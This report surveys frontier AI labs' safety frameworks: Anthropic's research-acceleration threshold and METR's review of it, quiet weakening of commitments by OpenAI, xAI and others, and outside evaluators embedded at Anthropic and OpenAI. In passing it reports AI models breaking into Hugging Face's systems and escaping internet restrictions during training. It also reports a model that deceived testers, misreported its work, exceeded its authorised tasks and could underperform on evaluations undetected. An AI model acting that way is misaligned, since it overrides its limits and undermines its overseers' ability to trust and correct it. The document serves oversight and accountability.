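The threshold for partial acceleration dates from the second version of the policy. In that version, a model crossed it if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic estimated that the effective compute used to train the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It set the threshold at two years of growth at that rate in a single year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

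In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez gives a simpler account of the threshold as it stood in 2026. She says Anthropic reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human help. METR calls the threshold an "early warning threshold" because it is meant to come well before AI can run that whole process.

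Anthropic published its next risk report, covering the period up to 15 July, on 14 August. The report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than any Claude model on the market, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that the pace had not doubled, because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models.

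In his commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it had not. He would have preferred companies to honour their thresholds even in cases they felt should not count.

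Anthropic published its next figure in September, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That was consistent with its view that it had not reached the threshold, but the speed-up could still have been 2 times.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, he concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, progress need not have doubled, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose progress is proportional to the square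 root of research effort times the square root of computing power. If computing power stays fixed, doubling research effort raises progress by only about 41%, and effort must quadruple for progress to double.

### What METR found in the autumn

Anthropic invited METR to check its August claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys, and data on who had contributed to progress. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

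METR published its assessment on 5 November. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed the difference mainly to three newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training them between July and October.

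| Estimate | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Research with and without AI | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Growth in test scores | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth in test scores before and after October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | The same | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | The same | 1.4 |
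| METR, overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offered two possible explanations of why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also raised two substantial doubts about the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate real progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like an acceleration.

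METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom contributed on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the work.

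METR's staff did not all agree on how to read the data, Chan and Huamani report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a large acceleration. This is mildly reassuring about METR's independence, because it had no earlier prediction of a doubling to defend.

### The redactions

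Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR could freely state its main conclusions, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and published a table of which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

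Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

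His argument is persuasive on this subject in particular. A drug company can publish a trial's results without teaching its competitors how to make the drug, whereas an explanation of how Anthropic accelerated its research would help anyone trying to do the same. But withholding that explanation also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which redactions served which purpose. METR had called the 2025 redactions justified on balance, but this time it told readers they would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

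Anthropic could instead show the full report to a public body that is bound to keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress ask for it, by subpoena if necessary. That would address McCandlish's worry about competitors and still let someone other than METR test the conclusions.

### The dispute over the threshold

A finding of "about twice" puts Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold it set for itself. Cotra, speaking for herself and not METR, wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

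METR's official opinion, given in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more careful and concerned an earlier date. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". After comparing the public August report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

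McCandlish neither accepted nor rejected this. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on what it counts. If it counts all acceleration, METR's best estimate of 2 meets it and the measured 1.9 falls just short. If it counts only the acceleration that AI causes, the figures are lower. For example, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made research about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. At the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI to double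 the pace by itself, which is within METR's range but well above its best estimate.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's older wording used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was 20% faster in the older period than in METR's baseline period, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6, and if it was slower, the figure would rise. The older wording also referred to effective compute, which a developer can't work out from test scores without further assumptions.

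Anthropic can therefore defend a finding that it is still below the line, and Cotra can defend hers. METR had also seen evidence it could not publish, which may support a crossing more strongly than the public figures do. But an early warning comes too late to be useful if it requires certainty, and Anthropic did not require it in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out a crossing. By that standard, the acceleration threshold should have taken effect by November 2026, since an evaluator with extensive access thought a crossing in July was plausible.

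The timing gave Anthropic reasons both to declare a crossing and to avoid declaring one. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and a declared crossing could have alarmed investors and obliged it to show that its security was ready. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and a declared crossing would have supported his warning.

### A delay that Anthropic can end

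Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and on 30 November Amodei announced a set of precautions in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how closely it behaves as intended). It would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and had begun to confine its most sensitive models to tightly restricted computers.

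Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, it can use the model for safety and security research once it has judged internal use safe. The wait gives people time to study the model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei called the wait a trial and proposed a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

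These steps resemble what the threshold calls for, especially the stronger protection against theft. But the delay was not a response to METR's published findings. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus for investors on 26 October, ten days before METR published. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can verify when training begins, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The prospectus offers some assurance because a false statement in it could have legal consequences, but it doesn't let outsiders check the January date.

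Mowshowitz was dissatisfied for a different reason. He argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practices Anthropic hopes competitors will copy are badly inadequate, and that the company encourages others to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself.

Nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to delay training whenever its safeguards fell short, it delayed training anyway. A company can evidently hold back without a binding rule when its leaders think the danger is serious enough. But an evaluator that found the safeguards still inadequate in January could not make the company wait longer.

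## How OpenAI, xAI and other developers revised their thresholds

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it released version 3.0 of its policy, and it explained why at length. Developers have made many smaller, less noticeable changes to their safety frameworks, and they often describe these vaguely or not at all.

### Counting the changes

Seven of the twelve developers with safety frameworks have revised theirs. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions to measure how much a reader would miss by relying on a developer's own account of a revision.

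Zhu counted any statement of what a developer will do as a commitment, even if it said "may" rather than "must". Zhu then looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firm it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength wasn't. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu coded it as weaker.

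Zhu then compared these changes with the changelog or announcement that came with the new version. Developers had published one for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers didn't mention 30% of these changes, which is Zhu's lenient rate of undisclosed change. They mentioned another 34% without making clear what had changed or in which direction, and the strict rate includes these too, for a total of 64%.

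The table gives four of Zhu's examples.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | What the developer announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Discusses how to improve the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Accelerating substantially "from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
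| OpenAI | Will continue to enable outside research and government access | May use outside evaluators at its discretion | Nothing |
| Meta | Does not release a model with "high" risk | May release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | The change itself |

METR could compare its estimate of Anthropic's progress with a threshold of two years' progress in one year, but Google DeepMind's new wording has no figure for an evaluator to use in this way.

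Developers weakened, removed or moved a commitment in 75% of material changes (230 of 306), excluding the 173 commitments they added. Including those additions lowers the share to just under half, but the count doesn't measure whether the new commitments protect the public as well as the old ones did.

Developers failed to describe 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But they left out almost the same share of each entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They seem to mention most weakenings, but to describe them less specifically than strengthenings.

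These figures have important limits. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks, and Anthropic is one of the developers studied. Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes and had a hypothesis to test, and no other person coded the changes. Two other Claude models mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%. The count gives every change equal weight, so lengthening the gap between reviews counts as much as removing a promise to stop training.

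In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues also found that developers had weakened some commitments "without clear justification". They warn that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker standard. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Zhu's method would miss a developer that relaxed such a vague standard without revising the document.

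### OpenAI's clause about careless competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed, one of the most one-sided revisions in Zhu's data. Yet its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for judging whether safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). It later dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work, and allowed itself to release models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards. Experts were divided, with some praising the clearer risk categories and the attention to newer dangers, such as models that evade safeguards.

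The revision also introduced an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

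The argument for the clause is that a safeguard only helps if it prevents harm that attackers couldn't cause some other way. If a less careful competitor's model gives dangerous help freely, OpenAI's refusals may frustrate legitimate users, or drive them to that competitor, without stopping many attackers. OpenAI also announced the clause before needing it, so using it would not break a promise.

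How much protection the public would lose depends on whether the two models have the same weak points. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 61% and still be more protective than the competitor. If every request that got past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the competitor's, an attacker who tried both models would succeed 40% of the time before and after the change. But if the two sets of safeguards failed independently, the attacker's success rate would rise from 43% to 63%. In that case the first condition should stop OpenAI from using the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds.

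Stelling and colleagues object that developers who measure risk relative to competitors could all weaken their standards over time. Google DeepMind also considers competitors' conduct in its release decisions. If each careful developer can lower its safeguards to just above the worst on the market, the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for everyone.

A competitor's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of that risk, and it isn't clear that it would have to announce this.

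OpenAI has since proposed that developers share capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Cautious companies would then be less likely to lose business to careless ones, and OpenAI would have less need for the clause.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

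In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

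The framework's text seems to support the critics. It mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger of a High cybersecurity model, but its list of required safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition. It also requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical in a tracked category.

Astra exposed a larger gap, OpenAI's lack of a written safeguard standard for Critical models. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had one. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

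OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. At the time, OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

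OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the response had involved stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. New security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

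Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the old framework to designate Astra as Critical and to declare its safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. Zhu's collection of published frameworks, whose coding rules date from that week, contains no newer version.

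It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. It had listed stricter controls on 7 August and could argue that these were the standard it needed to specify. But it stopped only part of the work, and nobody outside the company had an earlier standard to check the controls against. When OpenAI set out its requirements for Astra on 1 September, it asked for safeguards that "robustly prevent" serious misuse and quickly contain unauthorised actions, but gave no minimum score for either.

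The evidence on Astra was mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

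The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Setting a minimum score for each test in July would have left OpenAI less free to decide afterwards which results mattered most.

At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

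In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for its programme for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had said from the start that it would widen access to these abilities, but it can keep adding users without changing any threshold.

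### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

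Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

This decision is strong evidence that a developer can refuse a near miss without a binding rule. The launch was only weeks away, and the model was better than its predecessor in some respects. In the effort model, an evaluator can credibly send an AI model back if the missing work won't take long, and OpenAI may have seen the decision that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

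OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful. It was still selling a new product, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than a month. On 20 September, a different model had escaped its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Another failure, this time in a newly launched product, would have been very damaging. We therefore can't infer from the decision what OpenAI would do if it had neither a new product to sell nor a recent scandal.

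Outsiders also don't know what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The framework's thresholds concern abilities that could cause severe harm, but the model fell short on honesty and staying within its instructions. For such behaviour, the framework offers only phrases like "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. If OpenAI releases a later version, an outside evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard.

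### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, which develops the Grok models, did publish a number. Its framework made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, according to the text Zhu quotes. MASK is a test of whether a model will say things it doesn't believe when it is under pressure to lie. The limit was very lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but at least an outsider could check it.

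Gallagher dates the limit to August 2025. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This narrowed the rule just when a model had failed it, and the sentence Zhu quotes makes no exception for coding models.

The argument has some basis, since programmers may rarely ask a coding tool the kind of question MASK contains. But Gallagher points out that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on a user's behalf. A coding agent that lies about what it has done can hide a mistake or an unauthorised action. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of behaviour.

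xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also places it "just below the threshold", which makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonest answers. Unlike the many Gujarat readings clustered under a limit, this single result doesn't suggest manipulation, but it doesn't clearly show compliance either. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily shift the score by three percentage points, so the model's true rate might well have been over 50%.

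In June 2026 xAI removed the numerical threshold from its framework. The new version says only that the company will judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. The previous version had promised more thresholds based on other tests. Zhu found no changelog or announcement for this revision or any of xAI's earlier ones.

Google has also faced a dispute about which models its rules cover. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report, and Gallagher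 came to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

### Were the early thresholds badly drawn?

Developers can reasonably say that they wrote their first thresholds with little experience and had to correct them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary also said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

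A strict threshold can also distort the measurements it depends on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a developer that faces a milder consequence may be more willing to admit that its model is dangerous. Giving an outside evaluator the final say on the measurement could relieve the same pressure without weakening the consequence.

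The defence is weak for xAI. Its limit was too lenient and relied on one test, but xAI could have corrected this by lowering the limit or choosing a better test. Instead, it replaced the number with a general promise. Google DeepMind could likewise have replaced "2x" with a better figure if it thought the old one was wrong.

Some revisions do look more like learning. In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, while Meta strengthened thirteen and weakened eleven. But Google DeepMind clearly described eight of its ten improvements and none of its weakenings.

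A developer that finds a real mistake in a threshold can help its case by explaining the correction. Zhu cautions that an incomplete changelog doesn't prove concealment, since the people who write it may summarize a revision by theme and overlook individual changes. Publishing a copy with every edit marked would solve much of this problem. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

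## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can learn from a changelog only what the developer chose to record. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, where they can examine unreleased models, training records and internal safety tests directly.

On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, as the first step in his plan for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both promises came after weeks of public alarm about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

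OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research read records of a model's intermediate reasoning, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) and an earlier post. But developers usually called evaluators in when a model was almost ready to launch, too late to watch how it behaved in training. At that stage it is also hard to tell how a model came to pass a test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a safety research group, as saying that only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down.

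Developers also kept control of what evaluators could publish. When METR studied four developers' internal models in early 2026, each developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own what OpenAI redacted.

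### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

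Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. An information barrier within METR also prevents staff on other projects with Anthropic from seeing the team's findings.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). These terms look better than those of METR's November acceleration review, where Anthropic could redact anything not already public. But Anthropic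 counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so even narrow categories might cover much of what matters.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access and so far includes only METR.

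SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. An evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier therefore has a reason not to annoy Anthropic, although there is no sign that SecureBio has softened anything. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to test safeguards and check whether models behave as intended.

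Anthropic compares this arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the agreement with the most detailed public terms. It will send six people for four months to examine four claims:

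- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For this work, Apollo gets relevant code, training data and results, and can query intermediate versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable.

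OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A refusal would reduce OpenAI's credibility somewhat, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

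The other three have different tasks. OpenAI intends METR to search its largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR would choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. There was only a preliminary agreement for a further METR test of OpenAI's monitoring.

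Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well through unintended shortcuts), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contractor's.

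The agreements with METR and Apollo are the easiest to compare, since each places six people inside a company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Material relevant to the agreed claims, and staff OpenAI selects |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
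| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Payment | METR takes none | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand; METR may criticise their use | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Power to delay a release | None reported | None reported |

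OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he too concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise.

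### Questions fixed in advance, but no pass mark

The terms Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have described include no pass threshold and no consequence for failing an evaluation. Each company still decides whether to train, use or release a model after reading the evaluators' findings.

Apollo's four claims come closest to a threshold. Because Apollo published them before starting work, outsiders will notice if it answers easier questions in its final reports. One claim is fairly precise, since a single confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove it. The others require more judgment. If a model subverts its instructions in one test out of 10,000, and only under extreme pressure, Apollo will have to decide whether that means strong evaluations "elicit" subversion. It could have specified a rate beforehand. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases,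 which are structured arguments that training and internal use are safe enough, but even a clear finding against a claim wouldn't oblige OpenAI to do anything. Apollo's findings would have had a definite consequence if OpenAI had agreed not to rely on a safety case while an assessor disputed a claim in it.

The timing of publication may weaken even the evaluators' power to embarrass a developer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the repair period is a month and the launch is two weeks away, the public will read about the problem only after the model is on sale. Requiring the launch to wait until the repair period ends would solve this.

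### Money and the next contract

METR said that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, in keeping with its usual policy. It can afford to refuse payment because donors fund it. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But METR still depends on developers for access, and donors presumably support it partly because it has that access.

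Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said that the work was important and urgent, that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. One client's fees may matter little to Accenture as a whole because it is so large, though they could matter more to Faculty.

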